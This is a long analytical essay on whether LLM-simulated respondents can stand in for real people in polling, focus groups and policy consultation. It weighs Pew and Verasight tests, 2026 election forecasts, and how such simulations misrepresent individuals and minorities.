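*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives political parties more detailed advice about simulating focus groups, which are guided discussions among typically six to ten people. Parties use these groups both to test messages and to see how people form and defend political views when they talk to each other. The paper would allow simulations to help with testing messages, under stricter conditions as mistakes become more serious. It accepts simple personas for early ideas that stay inside the party, but the party must check the results with real people before it pays for advertising or targets voters. To learn how views form in discussion, the party must always use a human group.

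Their rule is that "simulation narrows options, but only human deliberation authorizes them", and they illustrate it with an invented campaign that has three possible messages. Simulated swing voters respond best to message A, but real groups prefer message B and doubt A for different reasons than the simulated voters did. The party then simulates attacks on B, finds it vulnerable on cost, rewrites it and tries the new version on another real group.

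"Authorizes" seems too strong a word for what a focus group does. Eight paid participants can't approve a policy on behalf of a country, and the party's leaders still make the decision. The ban on simulating discussions is also based largely on faults in current models, which tend to be too agreeable, drift from their assigned views, and leave out unusual opinions. Better models might not have these faults.

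Suppose a perfect simulation of a discussion shows that most residents would accept the congestion charge after talking about it for two hours. The real residents haven't talked about it and still oppose it. If the city goes ahead because of the simulation, it is holding them to an opinion they would have reached in a discussion that never took place. Dworkin objected to much the same thing in the case of the painting. The city could use the result as a reason to organise the discussion, since it suggests that people might change their minds.

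Feedback also makes it easier to hold decision-makers to account. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. They recommend that parties document how they built each simulation, have separate teams commission and interpret it, and give someone inside the party the power to demand a human focus group instead. Factions may also leak results from human focus groups selectively to win internal arguments, for which Novelli and colleagues cite the experience of Britain's Labour Party. But a real participant can tell a journalist that the party misreported what she said, and a resident who objected to the congestion charge can ask at the next council meeting what happened to her objection.

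### When the alternative is a bad consultation

Defenders of simulation can reply that this is an idealised picture of feedback. Many consultations take place after the real decision, and the people who take part are often unrepresentative. A council that holds a Tuesday evening meeting about cutting night buses may not hear from the cleaners who depend on those buses, because they are at work. A simulation could include cleaners in the right proportion before the council made up its mind.

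The faults that Novelli and colleagues find in focus groups support this reply. Recruiters tend to attract retired people, students and others with free time, along with some who take part mainly for the money. Confident speakers can dominate the discussion, and others keep unpopular views to themselves. Organising several groups in different places may take weeks, which is often too long for a campaign. Novelli and colleagues also accept that a simulation might be better than nothing for a party with no tradition of listening to voters this way.

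If the cleaners' only alternative is a meeting they can't attend, they might well be better off with a good simulation. They would lose little sovereignty, because the meeting gave them none, and the council might learn that some of them would lose their jobs if it cut the 4 a.m. bus. Enoch's distinction allows for people to benefit when a decision-maker correctly predicts what matters to them, even if they have no say.

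However, the simulation has to be right about the cleaners, and a model often has the least data on people whom nobody consults. The council also has to care about the result. A council that ignores real objections can ignore simulated ones even more easily, since simulated cleaners can't vote or strike. Novelli and colleagues also worry that parties that rely on quick simulations will gradually lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. A council might similarly stop looking for ways to reach night workers once it had a chart that seemed to include them.

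These dangers are smaller if the council uses the simulation to decide whom to ask. Novelli and colleagues suggest that simulated populations can show which groups a recruitment plan would miss and how their absence might change the responses. If the simulated cleaners object strongly to losing the 4 a.m. bus, an official can talk to real cleaners at the bus stop. They may care more about the fare, or have a better plan for the route.

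## Tests on events and questions the model had not seen

The council with the simulated cleaners wants to know how real cleaners would react to a cut it hasn't made yet, so a model's accuracy on old questions is useful only if it carries over to new ones. This is the first point on which supporters and critics of simulation disagree. Good evidence was scarce until the autumn of 2026, when Pew Research Center and the survey company Verasight published tests on answers that no model could have seen beforehand.

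### Skill and memory

A model that closely matches a survey from 2022 may have learned how different kinds of people form opinions, or its training text may have included the results. We can't tell which from the match alone. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* raises this objection to almost all earlier tests of simulated respondents, including the company's own.

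A model can look much better than it is if it has memorized test results. If its training data included the results for 80 of 100 test questions, and it gets all of those right but only half of the other 20, it will score 90% even though it will be right only half the time on new questions.

One way to avoid training leakage is to publish a prediction before the answer exists. In *Matching-LLM*, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024) posted a forecast of the American presidential election two days before the vote. Their simulated voters, played by GPT-4o, gave Donald Trump 319 electoral votes, and he won 312. But the simulation picked the wrong winner in eight states, and these errors happened to nearly cancel out in the total. Averaging each state's results from the previous two elections would have got only two states wrong.

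Training on an event's outcome doesn't always help a model predict it. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included the 2020 election results, yet its simulated voters gave party vote shares that were off by about 14 points in a typical state, partly because some states had few simulated voters. Averaging the results of the previous two elections gave an error of less than 4 points.

### Pew's digital twins

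Pew Research Center gave its digital twins three surveys that its panel members had taken in January, March and April 2026. The comparisons covered 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 pairs of a person and their twin, respectively. The researchers started simulating the March and April surveys the day after each human survey ended. They simulated the January survey some weeks later and used it to try out different set-ups. The main results come from Claude Opus 4.6 with the full profiles, including the 71 earlier answers and the social scientist's comments. The researchers used a low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers.

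In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and the other Pew researchers compared simulated and real answers to nearly 300 questions. The simulated percentages were off by 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The average error ranged from 11 to 15 points across the three surveys. The twins copied the same people who had answered the real surveys, so an unlucky sample can't explain these errors.

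One large error was on a question about how much people had heard about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI systems run on. Among real people, 25% had heard a lot, 49% a little and 26% nothing at all. The figures for the twins were 3%, 94% and 3%. The gaps are 22, 45 and 23 percentage points, an average of 30. A company planning to build a data center would have concluded from the twins' answers that almost everyone had heard a little about the subject, when about half the public had heard either a lot or nothing.

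| Question | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance, January | 37% | 46% |
| Approve of Trump's performance, April | 34% | 46% |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 36% | 48% |
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| China gains more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Chose "not sure", average for opinion questions that offered it | 16% | 4% |
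| Answered factual questions correctly, on average | about 50% | about 80% |

The approval figures are the most worrying for anyone tracking changes in opinion, because the twins missed the people who had changed their minds. Trump's real approval fell by three points between January and April, while the twins' approval stayed at 46%. Pew Research Center had last measured real approval that high in February 2025, just after he returned to office. The twins were within three points for Democrats, whose views had hardly moved. The error came from the Republicans' twins, whose approval stayed at 88% while real Republicans' approval had fallen to 69% by April.

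Such errors are harder to correct because they don't always go in the same direction. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, 93% of the Republican twins approved of the strikes, compared with 67% of real Republicans. But only 35% of the Republican twins said immigration officers may hide their faces, another policy of the same administration, compared with 67% of real Republicans. A pollster who took the first error as a sign that the model overestimates loyalty to Trump, and adjusted the Republican twins' answers to correct for it, would have made the second error worse.

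The low share of "not sure" answers matters especially for new policies, since many people have no opinion about something they have only just heard of. Pew Research Center had told the model that it was realistic for people not to know things. Even so, 98% of the twins answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people. Twins that didn't give the right answer nearly always said they didn't know, rather than picking a wrong one. People often believe things that are false, and a government deciding whether to explain a new tax needs to know how many people have misunderstood it.

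In Pew's study, the twins were no better on old questions than on new ones. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, an earlier Verasight report, tested a different system and found the expected advantage on familiar questions. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. These results probably mean that much-polled questions are sometimes easy for a model, and that accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on other questions.

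Morris and colleagues found that giving the model the latest news, as Aaru does, didn't help. Neither did using newer models or combining models, and increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that models overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability in 2024 by 10% to 40%, and that letting them search the internet didn't correct this.

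### Another model, another public

GPT-5.1, the other model Pew tested on its January survey, ran on the same low reasoning setting and had an average error of 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. Neither model was clearly better, but Pew found that they were accurate on almost entirely different questions. In the human survey, 74% of Republicans had a favourable view of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Opus predicted 85%, while GPT predicted that 63% would view him unfavourably. The survey also found that 60% of people wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Opus predicted 62%, while GPT wrongly predicted a minority, at 48%.

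Opus wasn't always more accurate than GPT. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the question about immigration officers' faces among those that at least one model answered to within five points. Opus missed it by 21 points, so GPT must have come within five. The researchers found no topic or type of question on which either model was reliably better. GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle, so a company's choice of model could determine whether its customers seemed passionate or indifferent.

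Smaller choices also matter. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing only the order of the facts they gave models about each respondent could shift the overall result by ten points or more.

The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* describes a simulated electorate, based on demographics, for a British by-election in June 2026. Most of the models predicted that Reform UK would win, but Labour won easily. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the real result, but the researchers, James Ransom and Richard Whittle, point out that nobody could have known to pick it before the votes were counted. If a dozen models make different predictions, one will probably look accurate afterwards.

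### Forecasts of the 2026 midterms

An election's vote count is a true figure that doesn't depend on any survey, so researchers could use the American midterms of November 2026 to test simulated voters.

Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races. For each state it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of voter characteristics, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. These are the errors in the margin between the two main candidates:

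| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count for more. It combines a lean shared by all the races with errors that vary from race to race. Subtracting the square of the lean from the square of the total error, then taking the square root, gives the varying part. This was √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and about 5.1 for the polls. The simulation was therefore almost as good as the polls at distinguishing between states, and a good part of its disadvantage came from leaning too Republican across all the races.

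The model also got the direction of most differences between groups right. Verasight reports that the simulated differences had a correlation of 0.79 with those in a large poll of voters, although they were too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024, all groups whose choices couldn't be predicted from a party label alone.

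In *Polling Without People*, the academics Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) made the opposite error with a more elaborate method. They gave each simulated voter a life story, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then went through the stages by which people are thought to answer survey questions, first about whether they would vote and then about whom they would choose. The simulated voters favoured the Democrats in the House elections by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers took the gap as a sign of leftward bias.

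According to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026), Democrats won about 56% of the vote and Republicans 42%, a margin of 14 points. The simulation was about five points too Democratic, and the polling average about five points too Republican. About half of the ten-point gap between them was therefore error in the polls, although before the election it had looked like error in the simulation.

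In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues forecast who would control the Senate. They simulated voters in 33 states with two models, DeepSeek and GPT6-luna, and made a second version of each forecast that gave the 2020 results 82% of the weight. All four versions gave the Republicans a majority, with 51 or 52 of the 100 seats. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* reports that the Democrats won a majority of 56 to 44. The forecasts assumed that Republicans would keep two other seats, which can explain at most two of the seven or eight seats by which they missed. The 82% weight had come from the 2020 election and had worked well in 2024. But the country moved sharply in 2026, and forecasts based mostly on the 2020 results could reflect little of that change.

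Three teams simulated American voters in the same election season. Verasight's and Jiang's forecasts were too Republican, and Jonaitis's was too Democratic. A campaign that had all three forecasts in October would have had no good way to tell which to believe or in which direction to adjust them.

### Interested testers and fallible polls

Neither Pew nor Verasight has much reason to want simulation to work. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) commits Pew to having real people answer its surveys, and Verasight sells access to a human panel. A company whose business depended on simulation might have tried harder to find a set-up that performed well.

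Pew's method may also have understated how accurate simulation can be. Pew had each twin answer separately to see where and for whom the model went wrong, but acknowledges that asking a model directly for the percentage of the public who hold a view is generally more accurate. A minister who wanted only that percentage might therefore get an error smaller than 12 points. However, the twins were based on far more information about real people than the personas most companies sell, so the test hardly seems unfair to those companies. A seller who thinks its system is better could publish predictions for Pew's next survey before the answers come in.

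Supporters of simulation can fairly point out that the polls did badly too. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat the final polling averages by an average of 3.5 points across Senate, House and governor races. In Georgia's Senate race, the polls were off by almost ten points. By that standard, missing by 8.3 points instead of 6.4 is not a disaster, and a party that can't afford polls in 14 states might reasonably settle for the simulation. The 14 races also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the same national swing affected all of them. If the swing had been towards the Republicans, Verasight's lean might have made its simulation look better than the polls.

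But the polls seem to have failed where pollsters stopped relying on what people said. Morris, who also co-wrote both Verasight reports and publishes polls with the company, finds that the better polls reached a politically representative set of people. He attributes most of the error to the models pollsters used to predict which of those people would vote, and the models that relied most on past voting seem to have done worst. His work as a pollster gives him an interest in this explanation. If he is right, the polls failed partly because they relied on predictions, which gives little support to replacing the rest of the poll with a prediction too.

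The most accurate AI forecast of the season also used answers from real people. FOX 13's *Polling after the 2026 midterms* describes how the Florida television station ran AI models on its own turnout calculations and on poll data about party loyalty among voters. The most likely scenario had Byron Donalds winning the governor's race by 1.1 points. He won by 1.3, while the final polls had him ahead by four or five. This is only one race, and the station chose to write about it afterwards, but it suggests that a model may make good use of poll answers even where it couldn't produce accurate ones itself.

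Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for simulation, because most voters stick to a party and journalists write so much about the candidates. Elections are harder than an ordinary survey in one respect, because the forecaster also has to predict who will vote. But a city that wants to know what residents would think of a new parking permit can't rely on party labels or years of polls, so nearly everyone may be as hard to predict as the independents were.

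### Policies nobody has tried

Reactions to an untried policy are the hardest to predict, and an argument from economics now known as the Lucas critique explains why. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments were using to predict the effects of their policies. He argued that people's behaviour depends on the policies they are used to, so a pattern found under one policy may disappear under another.

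Consumer spending was one of his examples. Suppose households have spent 90 cents of every extra dollar in the past, because most increases in their income were lasting pay rises. A government now sends each household a single payment of $1,000, and its model predicts that each will spend $900. But households that know the money won't come again may save most of it and spend only $100. The model would have passed any test on past data, but the pattern it relied on held only while most increases in income were lasting.

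The problem can be written in one line. Let a person's response be

R = f(x, p),

where x stands for the facts about the person and p for the policies in force. If all the data come from life under the old policy p₀, they can reveal at most f(x, p₀). The decision-maker wants f(x, p₁), the response under the new policy. Testing a model on more people and more questions checks the first function more thoroughly. Two models can agree on it perfectly and still differ by any amount on the second.

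A city that has never charged for driving into the centre is in this position. A model may have learned, from a time when driving in was free, that retired residents mind the traffic more than parents with young children do. Once the charge starts, some parents may find that the emptier roads save them half an hour, and some retired people may stop visiting their friends. The model would have to predict how people would rearrange their days and what they would think of the result.

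Lucas still wanted economists to predict how people would behave under new rules, but with models built from things a policy leaves alone, such as what people value. A language model may have learned something about what people value from the many who have written about why they hate tolls or love quiet streets. Its training data may also include accounts of congestion charges in other cities, even if the policy is new to the residents. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did well at predicting the results of experiments published after its training, which is some evidence that models can predict responses to things people haven't seen before. But the people in those experiments only read a message and answered some questions, and didn't have to change their daily lives by, for example, finding another way to get to work.

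A former YouGov researcher drew the line in roughly the same place, telling the New Statesman (2026) that simulated respondents might do for routine market research but could fail on anything novel. His example was the main party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes and hitting people during an election campaign. He thought a language model would have nothing to compare this with. A pollster could ask voters for their reaction the next morning, even though the event would be new to them too.

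Lucas's argument also counts against surveys. Residents who say they would hate a congestion charge are predicting their feelings about something they have never lived with, and they may be wrong. The city can run the charge for six months and ask them again, once they have paid it and know what the roads are like.

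## Whether predictions capture individuals and minorities

A forecast can correctly predict a city's average response and still be wrong about the few people a policy would hurt. Suppose the council asks a hundred residents to rate, from 0 to 100, how well they could manage without the 4 a.m. bus. Ninety are usually asleep at that hour and give a rating of 80. The other ten are cleaners who take the bus to work, and they give a rating of 10. A forecast of 73 would match the average but be far too high for the cleaners.

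A model that predicts 73 for everyone is off by 7 points for ninety people and by 63 points for the ten cleaners, an average error of 12.6. Some studies of simulated respondents subtract the average error from 100 and call the result accuracy. By that measure the model is 87% accurate, although it makes the same prediction for cleaners as for everyone else. Predicting 80 for everyone would score 93%. A model that predicts 30 for each cleaner and 65 for everyone else would show the council who depends on the bus, but it would score only 84.5%.

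### The parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much models know about individuals once the average no longer helps them. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific part + noise.

Suppose people rate their agreement that night buses are worth their cost at 50 out of 100 on average, and Maria rates hers at 85. Her deviation from the item mean is 35 points. She might answer differently on another day, so some of that deviation is noise. If her answers would average 80 over many days, 30 of the 35 points are stable and 5 are noise. Some people also give higher answers to almost everything. If Maria is usually 4 points above average, 4 of her 30 stable points come from this general tendency, and the other 26 reflect her view of night buses.

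Researchers can't ask Maria the same thing on many different days, but two days are enough if many people answer many questions. Noise on one day is unrelated to noise on another, so any correlation between people's deviations on the two days must come from the stable part. This gives

correlation = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance).

Toubia and colleagues' participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Across 49 of these questions, the correlation between the deviations in the first and second answers was 0.612. About 61.2% of the variation in deviations was therefore stable, and no predictor could be expected to explain more than that. The general tendency accounted for 6.4 of those percentage points and the question-specific part for 54.8, so people differ mostly in what they think about particular things.

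### What the models recover

Ahn and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the human item mean from both the real and the predicted answers, then squaring the correlation between the two sets of deviations. In the bus example, the model that predicted 30 and 65 would score 100%, while a model that gave everyone the same number would get no credit. They scored predictions from four earlier projects this way and also compared each model's ordinary accuracy with that of the item mean, calculated from other participants' answers.

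| Predictions tested | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | Model's squared correlation with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues' twins | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Twins of people from the same pool, in new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 voters, four attitude questions | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Kolluri and colleagues' trained model, on new experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

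The item mean was more accurate in all four cases, though it contains no information about the individual. The models did use a little information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins' predictions in the new studies to other participants, the 4.4% fell almost to zero. The usual tests would not have revealed how little the models used. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported how well the item mean would have done.

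Most of what the models missed was stable, so noise can't explain the poor results. Toubia's twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own answer to the same question a few weeks earlier recovered 58%. The twins had hundreds of the person's other answers, but those helped only when they were relevant to the question. The question-specific part that the model recovered came to 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about whether participants supported various policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions on other subjects, even though people's stable, question-specific differences were nearly as large there. Eyal and colleagues found the same pattern in couples, where asking a partner about some statements didn't help predict their answers to the rest.

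More information about each person raised the scores, but not by much. In the new studies, the squared correlation was 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. None of the other models or instructions the original researchers had tried exceeded 4.4%. The records contained more information than the model used. An ordinary regression on the same records reached 9.0%, but it had also learned from other participants' answers to the question, which the model never received.

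Training the models further on human answers made their predictions more varied but worse at telling people apart. In the new studies, the spread of predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the simulated crowd looked much more realistic. But recovery of the question-specific part fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

These figures also help explain why correcting simulated answers with a human sample has gained researchers so little. By the formula for effective sample size, a squared correlation of 5.3% would make 500 real respondents as informative as about 528, however many people the company simulated.

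### What remains of the 85%

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the scale on which Park and colleagues report 85%. Ahn and colleagues show that, on the similar measure Toubia and colleagues used, the twins reach 89% of retest accuracy, while giving everyone the average answer to each question reaches 93%. A high percentage of this kind therefore doesn't show that a model can imitate any particular person.

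Defenders can fairly point to the interview-based twins, which Ahn and colleagues did not test. These twins are clearly more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and they also do well on a measure that can't be inflated by predicting the average answer to each question. For each question with ordered answers, Park and colleagues estimated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. It averaged 0.64 for twins built from interviews and surveys, compared with 0.76 for people's own retest answers. For the twins in the new studies, the correlation was about 0.20. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.64, because Park's method estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than the correlation between recorded answers. But this difference in method probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

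The interviews were more useful partly because they covered much the same subjects as the survey questions that followed. Even after the researchers had removed questions that duplicated the interview, the transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In the economic games, which the interviews didn't cover, the correlation within each game averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 when people were retested. So Ahn and colleagues' claim, in their subtitle, that richer personas fail to deliver individual fidelity seems too sweeping. Richer personas can work when their contents bear on the question, as they partly acknowledge. Three members of Park's team have a commercial interest in the result because they co-founded the simulation company Simile, but they had designed the study and collected the data before founding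 it.

Defenders of simulation can also fairly object that the item mean isn't a practical alternative, because it is calculated from people's answers to the question being predicted, and a company that turns to simulation usually has none. But when predicting that mean for everyone scores better than the simulation, the simulation's score is not evidence that it captures individuals.

Many uses of predictions don't require simulating individuals. Ahn and colleagues accept that a study of a population's average needs only the average to be right. In the new studies, the model's average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages across 133 questions and missed them by about 9 points. That might be accurate enough for a drinks company choosing between two slogans.

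### Answers that disappear

A council that wants to know how many residents would object, but not which ones, needs the range of answers to be right as well as the average. Simulations often fail at this too. Pew Research Center found that on 47% of its questions, at least one answer option got no responses from digital twins, though every option got some from real people.

The missing answers often described uncommon experiences. Among American adults, 5% said they slept four hours or less a night, and 6% had trouble falling asleep every day. No twins gave either answer. Thirteen percent of people had visited at least ten foreign countries, compared with 1% of twins. Strong opinions were also rarer among twins. When asked how well the phrase "keeps his promises" described Donald Trump, 40% of people chose "not at all well", compared with 3% of twins.

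Predictions can miss a minority entirely even if a model makes the best possible guess about each person. If everyone's profile implies a chance of between 2% and 10% of sleeping four hours or less, the best guess for each person is that they sleep longer, so the predictions include nobody who sleeps so little. A model that predicted short sleep for the right share of people would describe the population better, but it would make more mistakes about individuals.

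Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found the same lack of variety in free-text answers. They asked people and four models from 2023 to describe their lives and opinions, and collected a hundred answers to each question from every group. The models' answers were more alike than people's by nearly every measure. For example, models answering as non-binary people repeatedly mentioned how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

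Wang and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to training that rewards models for producing likely text. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare answers. The later training that turns a model into a well-behaved assistant may contribute more, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the two GPT models, whose answers varied least. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, but GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

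### Groups that are too different

Answers that vary too little can also distort conclusions about which groups hold which views. Political scientists had GPT-3.5 answer in place of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020. It rated from 0 to 100 how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the main parties. The overall averages were fairly close to the real ones. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how warmth varied with each trait, such as age or income, when other traits stayed the same. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from those based on real answers, and about a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. Because the simulated answers varied so little, anyone using them to plan a new survey would also have chosen too small a sample. They would have calculated that 33 people were enough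 to detect a change in hostility between the parties, when the calculation from real answers gave nearly ten times as many.

Chen and colleagues found that demographic personas exaggerate the differences between groups, though people often worry that models blur them. They calculated the share of the variation in answers that a trait explains, which is the variation between groups divided by the total. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% among people and at least 60% in the simulations.

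A model can make groups look more divided than they are by exaggerating the difference between their averages and understating the variation within them. Suppose two equally large groups give average ratings of 45 and 55, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. The variance between the groups is 5² = 25 and the variance within them is 20² = 400, so group membership explains 25/425, or about 6%, of the variation. If a model moves the averages to 35 and 65 and halves the spread within each group, membership explains 225/325, or about 69%. The model's predictions then leave out many of the people who disagree with most of their own group.

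In up to 41% of cases, the models' answers to cross-cultural questions showed large gaps between groups where real people's answers showed almost none. A government relying on such results might prepare for a conflict between young and old that doesn't exist.

Information about individuals reduces these distortions by about half. In Park and colleagues' study, answers from demographic personas typically had 70% of the spread of human answers, while answers from twins built from interviews and surveys had 87%. People's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology, compared with 0.57 for demographic personas and 0.38 for the twins, so even the best twins made Americans look more divided by ideology than they are.

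### Groups as outsiders see them

A simulation may also attribute to a group the opinions that outsiders imagine it holds. Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, for example as a person with impaired vision. Others, from outside the group, answered as they thought a member would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

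When asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When one model was asked about immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision, its answer began with the remark that it might be unable to "visually observe" the Mexican border. A sighted person might imagine a blind person answering this way, though a blind person is more likely to talk about border policy.

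The likely cause is that text on the internet rarely states who wrote it. When a sentence mentions a blind person, the writer is often someone else, so a model learns to associate the label with what others write about blind people. Replacing labels with names might help, because names do appear next to what people write. When Wang and colleagues used names such as Darnell Pierre instead of labels such as "Black man", the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, with a few exceptions. This method can't help with traits that names don't indicate, such as blindness.

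The effect isn't confined to disadvantaged groups. The highest count on the question about belonging, 23 of 24, was for white people, perhaps because they seldom mention being white when they write. The effect also depended on the task, and disappeared when participants and models judged whether a message was offensive. All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, but they make no claim about models trained in other ways. The effect should be weaker in a twin built from an interview, because the model has the person's own words, but this is little help with groups nobody has interviewed.

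Still, a mistake about blind people may do more damage than the same mistake about white people, who have many other ways to be heard. Wang and colleagues mention studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind participants, and they see simulated personas as continuing that practice. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish the danger of wrong results from the injustice that occurs when models systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. If a transport company redesigns its ticket machines after consulting simulated blind passengers, it may end up with bad machines. It may also believe that it now knows what blind passengers think, and give less weight to a real one who complains.

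### When a few people bear the harm

How much these faults matter depends on how the harm from a decision is spread. If a company picks the less popular of two cola adverts, it loses some sales and nobody is much worse off. If a council cuts the 4 a.m. bus, every household might save a few pounds a year, but ten cleaners might lose their jobs. An accurate prediction of the average response would be very little help to the council in deciding whether to cut it.

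The council would be helped more by knowing that one resident in ten would struggle badly, even without knowing which ones. To compensate the cleaners or arrange a taxi for them, it would also have to know who they are. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling a model's predictions among people changes neither the average nor the spread. A shuffled simulation could correctly predict that ten people would be in serious difficulty but identify the wrong ten, and the council would then send the taxi to them. In medicine, the decision nearly always concerns a particular person. In the stroke study, always predicting the most common answer would have been very accurate overall, but wrong about every patient who would have refused the drug.

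Surveys can miss small groups too. If one resident in a hundred depends on the bus, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 500 has a less than 1% chance. But if no persona ever gives the answer a cleaner would give, simulating more residents won't produce it. People who work at night may also not reply to a survey. The council can go and find them, but a simulation gives no sign that their answers are missing.

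The people most at risk may also be the hardest to predict. Park and colleagues' simulations were least accurate for participants who hadn't finished high school and for those with household incomes under $10,000. Part of the difference is noise, because these people's own answers also changed more between the two surveys. The twins built from interviews and surveys also had smaller gaps in accuracy between education and income groups than the demographic personas did. But only 2.3% of the sample, about 24 people, hadn't finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, so there is little evidence that a twin works for such people.

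A model can still help a council look for people it has overlooked, because the range of responses matters more for this than their proportions. Wang and colleagues compared ways of getting the widest range of responses from a model, for uses such as anticipating the harms of a new app. Personas based on race, gender, age or disability were never necessary to get the widest range. Random personas with everyday details, such as a pet's name or a favourite meal, usually did best. A council could ask a few hundred of these what would go wrong if the 4 a.m. bus stopped running. One response might mention a night nurse who has to be home before her husband leaves for work. The council would then know to ask at the hospital, since the model can't show how many such nurses there are, or whether there are any.

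## What happens when decisions rest on a system's own forecasts

Asking at the hospital would tell the council whether any nurses depend on the 4 a.m. bus. If it asks nobody and cuts the bus because a simulation showed little opposition, it may never find out. Supporters and critics of simulation agree that models make mistakes. Their third disagreement is about whether anyone would notice the mistakes once an organisation stopped collecting real responses.

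Suppose a city lets a system manage its bus timetable. Each month the system draws up 100 possible changes, predicts what share of residents would approve of each, and makes the change with the highest predicted approval. It surveys nobody. The city's records will show one popular decision after another, because the only approval figures in them are predictions. If the system predicts 68% approval for a change and only 59% of residents approve, the records will still show 68%.

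A neighbouring city uses the same system but asks 500 randomly chosen residents about each change a month after making it. The city learns about the 59%, so it can reverse the change and use statistical calibration to correct later predictions.

Real organisations usually fall between the two. A drinks company sees its sales and a bus operator counts its passengers, so they will probably notice very large errors. But the drinks company can't tell from its sales figures how much more cola it would have sold with the advert it rejected.

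### Choosing the best forecast selects for error

We should expect the nine-point gap in the example when choosing the highest of 100 forecasts, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose true approval of the 100 changes averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The forecast errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to each other and to true approval. The change with the highest forecast is usually both more popular than average and overestimated by the system, because each of these raises its forecast.

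Each forecast is the true approval plus an error, so the standard deviation of the forecasts is √(5² + 5²), or 7.07 points. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning forecast is about 2.51 × 7.07 = 17.7 points above average. True approval and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that lead. The winner's true approval is therefore about 58.9%, and its forecast is about 8.9 points too high.

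In general,

overstatement = κ × τ² / √(σ² + τ²),

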